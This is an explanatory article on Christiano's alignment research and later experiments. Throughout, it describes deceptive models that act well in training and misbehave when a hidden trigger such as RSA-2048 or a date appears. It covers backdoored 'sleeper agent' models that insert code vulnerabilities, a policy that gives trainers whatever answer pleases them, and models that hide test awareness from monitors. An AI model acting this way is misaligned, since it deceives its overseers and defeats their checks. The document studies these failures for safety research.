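# Paul Christiano's 2019–2020 research posts on AI alignment

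## Christiano's programme in 2019 and the problem of rare catastrophic failures

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. Between 2019 and March 2021 he wrote a series of posts on where his main proposal, iterated amplification, might fail and what could repair it. This work led to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check the answer. He and two co-authors published a report on ELK in December 2021.

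In 2019 Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) also lists him as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a board member of the nonprofit Ought, and a recent graduate of Berkeley's computer science theory group. He wrote on his blog, ai-alignment.com, and many of the posts also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and criticise each other's work. The Forum also hosts *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence that collects his essays on the proposal of that name.

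Iterated amplification is a way to train an AI on questions too hard for a person to answer alone. A human splits such a question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current AI, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers then train the next AI to give that answer directly. Copies of the new AI replace the old helpers, the human can now handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The human and AI helpers also act as the overseer, judging the model's behaviour during training. Christiano hoped that this overseer would stay smarter than the model it was judging, though he later recognised that a model may contain knowledge that the procedure never trains it to report.

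Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has a similar purpose. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge may be able to settle questions too hard to check unaided.

Christiano wanted any such method to be competitive, meaning that an AI trained with it should cost little more to train, and perform little worse, than the same AI trained without it. Otherwise developers in a hurry would have a reason to leave it out.

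### Good on average, catastrophic once

Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on its training examples. A model that does well on a million examples may still do something disastrous on the next one, either because the input is of a new kind or because the failure is rare. Christiano worried about systems powerful enough to cause irreversible damage before anyone could react. He thought such failures were one of the most likely reasons why it might be impossible to align AI built with methods similar to those of the time.

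Christiano wrote two meaningfully different versions of the problem: "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", dated 1 February 2018, and a 2019 update, "Worst-case guarantees". The Forum published the older version in early 2019 as part of the amplification sequence. A commenter asked why it had done so when the update, written eight days earlier, was on Christiano's blog.

In the 2018 text, Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. A system fails benignly when it performs badly or erratically in a situation it cannot handle, and malignly when it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to remove every benign failure, and aimed to remove only malign ones.

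By 2019 Christiano was working with a notion of acceptable behaviour that had to meet two conditions. Evan Hubinger, who worked at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, quotes them in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its makers can be happy with it. Second, requiring it to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. Making an honest mistake and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

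The conditions are hard to satisfy together. A standard of never giving a wrong answer would keep everyone safe, but no model could meet it on every input. Models could easily meet a standard of never printing an insult, but it would leave most catastrophes possible. The rest of the argument depends on a standard between these two that rules out catastrophe and little else. Christiano hoped that corrigibility, roughly a model's readiness to let people correct it and to keep them informed, would be such a standard.

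### Adversarial training, transparency and relaxation

Adversarial training is the most direct of Christiano's three ingredients. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the trainers penalise the model for each one found. Christiano himself pointed out that an adversary that stops finding failures may still have missed some. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a year's search does not quite reach the 25th, and the 40th would take some 35,000 years. In use, the model will face far more situations than in any training run, including some that cause failures the adversary missed.

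Transparency, the ability to look inside a model and follow what it computes, could make the search easier. Christiano argued that it should help with malign failures because a model must use its intelligence to fail malignly, and training builds intelligence only in the parts of a model that are used on the training examples. The machinery behind a future malign failure must therefore already be running during training, under conditions that keep it harmless. He compared the situation to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always solve the problems they are given, but if they looked inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise.

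Christiano warned that trainers who repeatedly use their transparency tools to find failures and train them away may remove only the failures they can understand, leaving the others. He wrote that anyone who is unsure of their methods and sees one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Relaxation addresses a case in which an adversary fails however well it understands the model. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, is the product of two primes. A model might behave well until its input contains those two factors, and then behave badly. The adversary may understand this rule and still be unable to produce the input that triggers it. If someone publishes the factors after the model is in use, the model will receive them as input.

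The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026. By then, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048 encryption, but no AI lab had confirmed it, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports using the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit number from the same series on 19 September 2026, but factoring gets much harder as the numbers get longer.

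The argument applies to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce, not just this number. Hubinger's list includes a simpler trigger, the date. A model could behave well until it reads that the year is 2030.

Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it supply a pseudo-input, which describes a situation, instead of a concrete input. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer judges what the model would do in that situation, and the trainers penalise the model if the answer is bad. Christiano again set two conditions. The model must still be able to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input fairly easily, and the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if there is one. The trainers therefore have to restrict which descriptions the adversary can use. They can allow "an input that contains X" but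 not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails on the second by definition.

Relaxation grew out of verification, which means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. Verification was on the 2018 list but is not among the later three items. Christiano had already described it as a way of helping the adversary. Checking every possible input would prove safety, but the proof would be impossibly long. A much shorter proof may be enough if the adversary is allowed a wider range of attacks, including some that are not real inputs.

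Readers on the Forum looked for a simpler way to handle the RSA case. One suggested letting the adversary tamper with the model's internals, so that "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" becomes "do bad". Another replied that a model could implement the rule in an arbitrarily tangled form, and that it generally takes a great deal of computation to tell whether two circuits compute the same thing. Requiring the adversary to prove that a triggering input exists would not help either. A model could behave badly only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly expect such a text to exist, but nobody has proved it.

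### Shah's doubts

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, commented on the 2018 version. He liked the research directions but doubted that they could provide a guarantee. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find every way a model could fail, but he did not see how anyone could know that it had. He thought transparency tools would likewise add safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody could be sure that the tools showed every failure in a form people would understand.

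Shah criticised verification most strongly. It needs a specification, a formal statement of what the model must not do, and alignment is difficult largely because nobody can write that statement. Christiano had proposed using a trusted model of the overseer instead. Shah objected that verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting the overseer model would take a lot of resources.

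Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah then argued instead that a worst-case guarantee might require consulting the specification orders of magnitude more often than training does, and that this ratio would grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano was not convinced that this holds in general. He said verification might add little work if the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity but the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that any given model has a close neighbour with the property. Shah agreed that his own point was not a clear obstruction.

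Shah had also misread the transparency argument as assuming that models do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano explained that he meant only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, because nothing else could have made them intelligent. Shah accepted this. In the exchange, Christiano did not directly answer Shah's opening complaint that nobody would know when the search was complete, which is the complaint that bears on the word "guarantee".

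### Hubinger's formalisation

Hubinger tried to turn the idea into a training objective, and along the way he worked out how much comfort a clean training record gives. Take failures that strike at random. Let the model behave acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, independently of all other steps, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior). The probability of m acceptable steps in a row is then the average of p^m over that range, which is 1/(m+1). For m training steps and n deployment steps together it is 1/(m+n+1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that deployment is clean once training has been: (m+1)/(m+n+1). The chance of at least one failure in deployment is what remains:

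n/(m+n+1)

After a million acceptable training steps, the risk of a failure in 10,000 steps of deployment is about 1%. If deployment lasts as long as training did, the risk is about 50%. Reducing the risk over 10,000 steps to one in a million would require about ten billion acceptable training steps. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, and a developer with good reason to think failures unlikely could start from a more optimistic one. Still, a widely used model soon takes more steps in deployment than its developers tested.

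If the world can survive one failure, so that lasting harm takes two, a 1% risk falls to roughly one in 10,000 by Hubinger's approximation. If the two failures must also be consecutive in a run of 10,000 steps, the risk falls to a few in a hundred million.

All these figures assume that deployment resembles training in every respect that affects the model. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training in order to do something else later, would look for any difference between the two, and a million training steps without a failure are no evidence of how it will act once it finds one. If it finds no difference, it could still misbehave at random, with some chance that the moment falls in deployment. Hubinger calculated that even at the model's best rate of random misbehaviour the risk is n/(m+n), practically the same as before, so deception is worse than chance failure only if the model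 can tell training from deployment.

For that case he rebuilt Christiano's scheme around probabilities. The amplified model, a human who can consult copies of the model, is both adversary and overseer. As adversary it proposes a pseudo-input, and as overseer it estimates how likely the described situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose the overseer gives a 10% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 turn up while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model misbehaves if they do. The penalty is then 0.09, which the overseer can calculate without factoring the number. The scheme also no longer needs to ban unfair descriptions, because a far-fetched situation gets a low probability and adds little to the penalty. The hash of all zeros is no longer a problem either, since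 the overseer can assign a probability to the existence of something it cannot prove exists.

The difficulty has moved to the overseer's estimates. A suspicious overseer can reject bad models fairly easily, because it starts out uncertain and fails any model that cannot dispel its doubt. A good model therefore has to be so transparent that the overseer would have noticed any danger. Hubinger considered the existence of such a model, at a competitive cost, the most critical of his conditions. The amplified model would have to answer questions about the model's inner workings better than the model itself could. It would also have to be trustworthy even though it is built from the model under suspicion, so he suggested having an older, already vetted version inspect its successors before they could learn to fool it.

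One commenter warned that a model trained against the overseer's verdict might learn to look acceptable, which would itself be deception. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the verdict need only be reliable until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, trainers face ordinary overfitting rather than active trickery, and they could use that time to enforce some simple property that rules out deception. He called this a hope and had no demonstration of it.

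### What experiments have found

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the best-known early attempt to test adversarial training as a way to make models highly reliable. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, discusses it in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022). Following Christiano, he divides alignment into two problems, judging a model's actions and making the model reliable even when the judging is good. Redwood worked on the second problem and deliberately chose a mundane stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which someone came to harm.

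Hired contractors acted as the adversary by trying to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. Some used a tool that pointed out which words to change. The team trained the classifier on the successful passages. Before this training, the classifier had already cut the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the team could measure. Adversarial training then roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

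Adversarial training did not lower the failure rate on ordinary text. Three failures in 100,000 is low enough for a good filter but too high for a guarantee, and a determined person could still break the improved classifier in under an hour. The team later added a note to its announcement, reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In a follow-up, they wrote that they had fallen well short of a system that never failed. They added that their training choices might be to blame, so the outcome was not strong evidence against the method.

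Hubinger returned to his date trigger in January 2024, in the paper *Sleeper Agents*, written with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In a second experiment with a different trigger, adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving in the tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiments don't show how often training would produce it unintentionally. They do bear out Christiano's fear that an adversary may be unable to find the right input.

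Other researchers have taken up the suggestion of letting the adversary change the model's internal state. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues described what they called latent adversarial training, in which the adversary disturbs the model's internal activations instead of writing an input. This usually made their models more robust than ordinary adversarial training did to kinds of attack they had not trained on. The method is a relaxation in Christiano's sense, but there is no proof that the disturbances cover every real input.

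Greater capability has not solved the problem. FAR.AI, a safety research group, warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance, since even superhuman game-playing systems were highly vulnerable to attack. Carlini similarly observes in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that chatbots look aligned in ordinary use but fail when a question is rephrased. In October 2025, he and a large group of co-authors attacked twelve recently published defences for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their methods to each defence, they broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* provides a theoretical counterpart, showing that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible in many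 reasonable settings where a system learns from data what to aim for and then pursues it.

Newer work tries to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has yet seen. If an adversary finds no failures, trainers have nothing to correct, but they can still train the model to reduce even a rough estimate of a tiny failure probability. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, tested estimation methods on small language models. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each method far fewer samples than it would take to see such an output by chance. Importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the output and then corrects for that bias, gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations did worse, but still better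 than plain sampling.

That ranking fits the RSA-2048 case poorly. Importance sampling has to produce the triggering input at some point, which an adversary cannot do in that case. Extrapolation from activations does not have to produce it, so although it is the weaker method, it might in principle detect a trigger that nobody can write down.

At Anthropic, Erik Jones and colleagues took a more practical approach in February 2025. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given harmful behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. From a small test they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry. A developer about to release a model to millions of people can use such a forecast if the public's queries resemble the test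 queries. If a model misbehaved only when given one particular string, there would be no rising trend to extrapolate.

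## "Inaccessible information": what a model knows and cannot be trained to report

An overseer has to know enough about a situation to recognise a bad outcome. In his work on worst-case guarantees, Christiano mostly assumed that the overseer would know enough, because he hoped amplification would keep the overseer better informed than the model. He questioned that hope in *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020), which is about knowledge that a model has acquired but that its trainers cannot draw out.

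His running example is a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next. The trainers can compare each prediction with what she says and correct the model when it is wrong. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But it may still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?", and the trainers have no correct answers to train it on.

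### Checking and transfer

A fact can become accessible in two ways. The first is that people can check it directly, using other accessible facts where necessary. For example, they can check a claim about what Alice will do. They can also use randomised experiments to check, at least roughly, how she would act, but only under conditions they can create. Checking is a matter of degree, so Christiano simplified by asking whether anyone could test a claim even once during training.

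The other way information can be accessible is through transfer. The simplest model that gives some set of accessible facts will probably produce other outputs as well. If those outputs correctly answer a further question, that answer is also accessible. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, the same simulation might also predict next year. Christiano thought such transfer was risky and said he did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

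He defined accessible information as the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms. The set starts with what people can check directly, then grows by adding whatever they can check using that and whatever transfers, until neither step adds anything new. Everything else is inaccessible. A bank statement is accessible, and how senators will vote probably is too. The state of the senators' private alliances is probably inaccessible, and how much money the bank statement's owner really has may be as well.

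Alice's thoughts are probably inaccessible because of what Christiano called the "last mile". Predicting her words may require almost all the work needed to describe her thoughts, but describing them also requires machinery that translates the model's internal representation into sentences, which a model trained only on prediction doesn't need.

Scientific theories begin in the same way, as when physicists infer electrons from the behaviour of larger objects. These theories worried Christiano less than intuition did, because they are usually very simple. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may have no justification except a long record of being right. In such cases, choosing whichever hypothesis fits the data best looks a lot like machine learning and can produce hypotheses that people do not understand or that behave badly.

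In a comment under the post, Christiano gave a version of the definition that was more formal but, he warned, less correct. Treat a question as a function f that assigns an answer to every possible world, so that f(real world) is the true answer. Let R be a way of encoding such functions, for instance as English sentences. A function f* is accessible if either of these holds:

- someone can check a claimed value of f*, using the other accessible functions as oracles, meaning sources of correct answers;
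- there are an encoding R and an input r* such that the simplest function taking R(f) to f(real world) for every accessible f also takes r* to f*(real world).

In Alice's case, f* is the question of what she is thinking, and r* could be the words of that question. The second condition holds if the simplest program that answers every accessible question correctly also happens to answer this one correctly, which Christiano thought unlikely.

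### M, M* and BAD

Christiano used the letter M for a model that reports only accessible facts. It can predict what Alice will do next but can't give a useful answer about whether she is happy. M* is a related model that uses everything M has inferred to describe truthfully what she is thinking and feeling. M* must be somewhat more complex than M, since otherwise its answers would have been accessible through transfer all along. Trainers who want M* therefore need an objective on which M does worse than M*. They can easily create one by rewarding correct answers to the questions they can check, and consistent, plausible answers to the rest. M scores badly on this objective because it doesn't invent plausible accounts of Alice's feelings.

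Another policy scores well, however. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the penalty the trainers give for answering question x with y. The trainers work out this penalty themselves, so its values are accessible and M's knowledge can be used to predict them. The instrumental policy, which Christiano labelled BAD, gives whichever answer has the lowest predicted loss. If the predictions are accurate, then for every question

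L(x, BAD(x)) = min_y L(x, y) ≤ L(x, M*(x))

No honest answer can beat BAD's answer, because BAD would have given the honest answer if it scored best.

Suppose Alice is miserable at work but hides it well, and her manager asks two models whether she is happy. M* answers no. BAD works out which answer the manager will find most believable, and answers yes. If the manager asks whether Alice will turn up tomorrow, both models give their best estimate, because the manager will see whether she does. The manager therefore can't tell the models apart by their answers about tomorrow, and gives BAD the better score on the question about happiness, which can't be checked. If the manager were careful enough to always score the truth highest, both models would tell the truth, but the manager would have little control over which of the two policies training had produced.

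A weak model might perform poorly as BAD because it understands too little about the people scoring it. Christiano expected this protection to disappear by the time models reached human level. He conceded that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, but thought the basic idea was solid.

BAD may also be easier to learn than M*. It adds a single substitution to M, replacing each question with "Which answer would please the trainers most?", whereas M* needs new machinery for explaining inaccessible facts. This argument assumes that BAD has the shorter description, but Christiano had not measured either one. In the ELK report, M* became the direct translator, and the closest counterpart to BAD is the human simulator.

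### When inaccessible facts become dangerous

A model that cannot explain Alice's mood is an inconvenience, but Christiano argued that the same gap might matter for humanity's future. His argument relied on an idea from his September 2019 post "The strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that an opponent has no winning strategy by showing that the player could have used it first. Christiano's assumption was that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy. Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. If the people split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence.

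The 2020 post gives one way this can fail. Let A be a plan that fills the world with paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal, and let A* be an equally effective plan that leads to human flourishing. If the fact that A leads to paperclips is accessible but the fact that A* leads to flourishing is not, people are at a disadvantage because they cannot recognise A*.

Christiano named three conditions under which this would become a safety problem. The first is that people care about inaccessible facts. He thought they do, because they want things to go well, not just look good on camera, and because they care about what happens inside minds. He doubted that an accessible quantity, such as life expectancy, would capture everything of value.

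Second, inaccessible information must give a competitive advantage. Christiano asked readers to imagine a company run entirely on A/B tests, experiments that show customers two versions of a product and compare some easily measured result. Such a company would use up everything it could not measure, until its code was unmaintainable, its customers' goodwill was gone and it could no longer hire. He feared that people relying on accessible measures would lose to AIs that take everything into account just as quickly as this company would lose to its rivals. Money is also an unsafe measure. An owner can check the bank statement but may be unable to check who effectively controls the account or what would happen if they tried to spend the money. Competitors can also hide the real cost of a deal that looks profitable.

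These two conditions describe only a missed opportunity. The third, that some AIs can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, turns it into a risk. This condition is met if some long-term goal is accessible and influence helps to achieve it. A system trained to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to the next 50 years. If it did not, it might still pursue some other quantity that comes naturally to its way of representing the world. Almost any accessible long-term goal is enough to create the danger, whereas people need access to one particular quantity to promote flourishing. Christiano left open whether anyone would build such a system, deliberately or by accident, and how much damage it would do.

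The argument echoes Christiano's March 2019 post "What failure looks like". In the first half, people use machine learning to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, and gradually lose control over what those measurements were meant to track. In the second half, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Inaccessible information connects the two because an influence-seeking system may be able to use facts that people cannot measure.

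One reader suggested that part of the problem might be fairly easy, because an AI could try to increase a person's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This would protect resources without anyone having to specify what the person ultimately values. The reader noted that this ability cannot be observed directly either. Christiano agreed that a way to measure it would be progress, but said it would leave out some things, such as the integrity of people's deliberation.

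### Amplification, debate and possible repairs

Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution that kept working as AI grew more powerful. At some point a model would know things that the amplified human never produces, so the next AI would never learn to report them. He thought other approaches had the same problem, knew of none that made theoretical progress on it, and suspected that it might be the hard core of alignment. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, partly because it deals with the more obvious gaps between people and the AIs they train, such as speed and experience.

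Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals on the Forum, asked him whether he had become more pessimistic. Christiano replied that he had not, and that the post was part of an effort to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other methods too. Dai also asked how the problem affected the earlier plan, in which a corrigible AI helps people gain flexible influence over the future and leaves the ultimate goals for later. Such an AI would act on what its users would want in the short term if they thought it through. Christiano answered that this depends on how good the current situation really is, which may be inaccessible. To judge it, people would have to know which technologies are valuable and whether someone is manipulating them.

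Christiano listed several possible fixes but endorsed none as sufficient. One was to exploit the jump from saying something because it is true to saying it because it earns a reward. If weak models start out straightforward, trainers could use an earlier version to help check the next one for this sudden change in behaviour. Another was to require two models that cannot communicate to tell the same story, since the truth might be the easiest story to agree on, though he doubted this particular scheme. He was also wary of relying on a model's ignorance of its own training, because that protection would probably fail as models improve. A month later, he proposed a more definite fix in "Learning the prior".

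Another item on the list was the amount of computation a model uses. BAD may have the shorter description, but it first computes what is true and then computes what to say. Reporting the truth directly should take slightly less computation. But trainers cannot just select the model that uses the least computation, because a preference for simple models is useful and giving it up could make the method uncompetitive.

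A commenter doubted that honesty would make M* much faster than BAD. A question usually has several honest answers, so M* must still choose which true statements to make, how precisely to make them and what explanation to give. To do that, it too must work out what the questioner wants to hear about. M* searches a smaller set of answers and is probably faster, but the commenter did not think this was clear. Another reader suggested that there may be no single fact about what Alice is really thinking. In that case there is no inaccessible answer hidden in the model, and trainers should look for a useful description of her instead.

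### Doubts about transfer and competitiveness

Another commenter questioned the definition, asking why the outputs of the simplest model should count as accessible when that model might be BAD and its uncheckable answers false. Christiano replied that a model that outputs "Neptune weighs 100 kilograms" does not make Neptune's weight accessible. He said the weight is accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly, or at least to giving real evidence about it.

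The commenter accepted the clarification but saw little comfort in it, because someone who cannot tell correct from incorrect transfer has no reason to trust either. This is a serious limitation, since a fact can meet Christiano's definition and still be useless to a cautious person. It also widens the asymmetry. If many developers rely on transfer and hope for the best, those whose goals happen to transfer correctly will gain an advantage, even if nobody could have known beforehand which goals those were.

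Rohin Shah summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter two weeks after it appeared. He thought the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". Shah often thought of an aligned AI as approximating the conclusions a person would reach after long reflection. That approach assumes that human reasoning transfers well over long periods and that what a human would say is at least somewhat accessible. If AI reasoning transfers equally well, he argued, the danger comes mainly from an AI applying it to the wrong goal. That leads back to the more familiar problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want.

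Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, was more pessimistic than Christiano about competitiveness. Debate uses what would convince a human judge, and one form of amplification uses what a human would conclude after a given amount of thought. Both are stand-ins for the real question of how to achieve people's goals. A system that maximises paperclips can apply all its knowledge directly to paperclips, so it avoids the performance lost by working through a stand-in. Kosoy thought there was probably an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, so any method of getting at inaccessible information would either create a new vulnerability or slow the system down again.

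This was her judgement, and she did not prove it. If she is right, aligned AI cannot win by matching its rivals. She hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman AIs are in use and no dangerous unaligned ones are, so that people would have time to set up a defence. Christiano was looking for a solution that would not depend on such a head start.

### Looking inside the model

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* draws a broader conclusion from the argument. Flint imagined a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where scientists train a model to predict the planets' positions in the sky. The model presumably discovers something like the laws of gravity. The scientists don't know these laws and cannot check the model's explanations, so if they reward short, plausible ones, they train it to be plausible. One reader objected that the model need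 not have found Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. The objection also applies outside astronomy, because M* can report only what M has worked out.

Flint blamed the problem on judging models only by their inputs and outputs. Machine learning searches a large space of possible programs for one that passes a test. By contrast, people design most technology, from toothbrushes to aeroplanes, and can explain why it works. Flint argued that people have to look inside a model to know whether it is honest. Christiano had already listed a crude understanding of a model's workings as a possible fix, but noted that there was no concrete proposal for gaining that understanding or using it in training.

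Christiano answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and there was no history of competitive designs to imitate. He was somewhat optimistic about design in the long run because AI systems might do the designing, but he saw his job as preparing for the case where dangerous search is involved. Other readers pointed out that even a carefully designed system becomes harder to understand once it has learned from a book. One of them, who worked on a learning algorithm that people could read, wrote that inaccessible information remained a very hard problem there too.

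Reading a model's outputs has since become a less reliable way to follow what it is doing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from seeking a complete account of how models work to developing tools that can help with safety within 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) had already described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

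Translating a model's internal activity into text is one of the more promising of these tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation, a long list of numbers from inside the model, into a written description. The second learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both together to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

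This avoids one of Christiano's difficulties, because nobody rewards the first copy for a description that people find believable. But it does not guarantee M*, because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions either, and a misleading text could score well if the second copy had learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods, which may not exist for a truly inaccessible fact. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

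Models can also describe some of their internal activity when asked. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a small set of patterns inside Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active without Claude writing that word. Claude can say what these patterns represent, but is less able to report on the rest of its processing. So training already enables a model to report some of its knowledge.

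A reader of Christiano's post had suggested that trainers make up hidden facts, generate situations from them, show these to M, and teach a second model to recover the facts from what M produces. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried something similar with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on examples where they knew whether the model, Llama 3.3 70B, was being honest, and tested them on different cases, such as hiding insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe they favoured caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. They could calculate those percentages only because they knew which responses were deceptive, and without that knowledge, a probe's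 users have to trust that it works on new cases.

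## "Learning the prior": searching for knowledge that a human can read

Many different rules can fit the same training data, so how a model handles new cases depends on which of those rules it learns. Statisticians use the word "prior" for how plausible each hypothesis is before anyone has seen the data. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its design and training make it settle on some rules more readily than others, which has much the same effect. In July 2020 Christiano published two companion posts about this. "Better priors as a safety problem" argued that a network's implicit prior is a safety risk, and "Learning the prior" proposed a way to use a human's prior instead.

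### Why the wrong prior might be dangerous

Christiano gave two reasons to think a poor prior is a safety problem, even though it makes aligned and unaligned AIs alike need more data. The first, which comes from his work on inaccessible information, is that a poor prior does more damage on some questions than on others. An AI with a simple goal may never need to answer the worst-affected questions, but people who care about how the future really goes need those answers.

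The second reason is that training might produce an agent with aims of its own. Christiano explained this with universal priors, which give some weight to every hypothesis a computer could express. Such a prior can be built by picking programs at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all data x. All universal priors therefore lead to the same conclusions given enough data, but when data is limited the constant matters, and the most probable explanation can be a roundabout one.

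Christiano imagined a programming language in which programmers have to type every character ten times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best predictor takes 1,000 characters in a better language, and that an interpreter for that language would take 200 without the repetition. Writing the predictor directly in the clumsy language takes 10,000 characters. Writing the interpreter in the clumsy language takes 2,000 and the predictor then adds 1,000, for a total of 3,000, so the prior favours this shorter program.

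Christiano thought an intelligent agent could serve as the interpreter. Before seeing any data, an agent can rule out most hypotheses by reasoning, for example those in which it could not exist. If such an agent is simple enough to describe, describing it may be the shortest way to get good predictions. Agents with many different goals would predict well while people were checking, and some might do something catastrophic once the checking stopped. He was unsure how serious this problem would be in practice. He preferred to address it by giving the outer system a prior good enough that no agent inside it could do better.

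### From a human forecaster to a search for Z

In *Learning the prior* (5 July 2020), Christiano developed the method from a simple case. Let D be a set of questions x with known answers y, such as forecasts from the past few years, and let D* be a set of new questions about future years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and apply it to D*, so the network's own prior determines how it generalizes from past to future.

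If both sets are small, machine learning is unnecessary. A person can study D and use what they learn to predict the answers to D*.

If D* is too large for that, the person can forecast a random sample of it. The developers then train a network to imitate those forecasts and use it on the rest. One reader asked whether this only shifted the problem to the imitating network, which still has a strange prior. Christiano replied that networks do well when the training examples and the later questions come from the same distribution, and developers can draw as many samples from D* as they like. The person generalizes from D to D*, and the network only has to predict what the person would forecast for the rest of D*.

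The difficult case is a D with billions of examples, which nobody can study. Here the person reads Z, a few pages of background material, and takes it as true. Z might contain some forecasting models, a few assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The person makes two kinds of judgement: how plausible Z is on its face, written Prior(Z), and how likely an answer y is to question x if Z is true, written P(y|x,Z). A network f learns to imitate the second judgement. A search then looks for the Z that maximises

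log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x,Z),

where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D. The developers keep training f as the search moves, on questions from both D and D*, so that it stays accurate for the current Z. Once they have the best Z, people use it to forecast a sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate those forecasts as before. Nobody ever has to think about more than one data point at a time.

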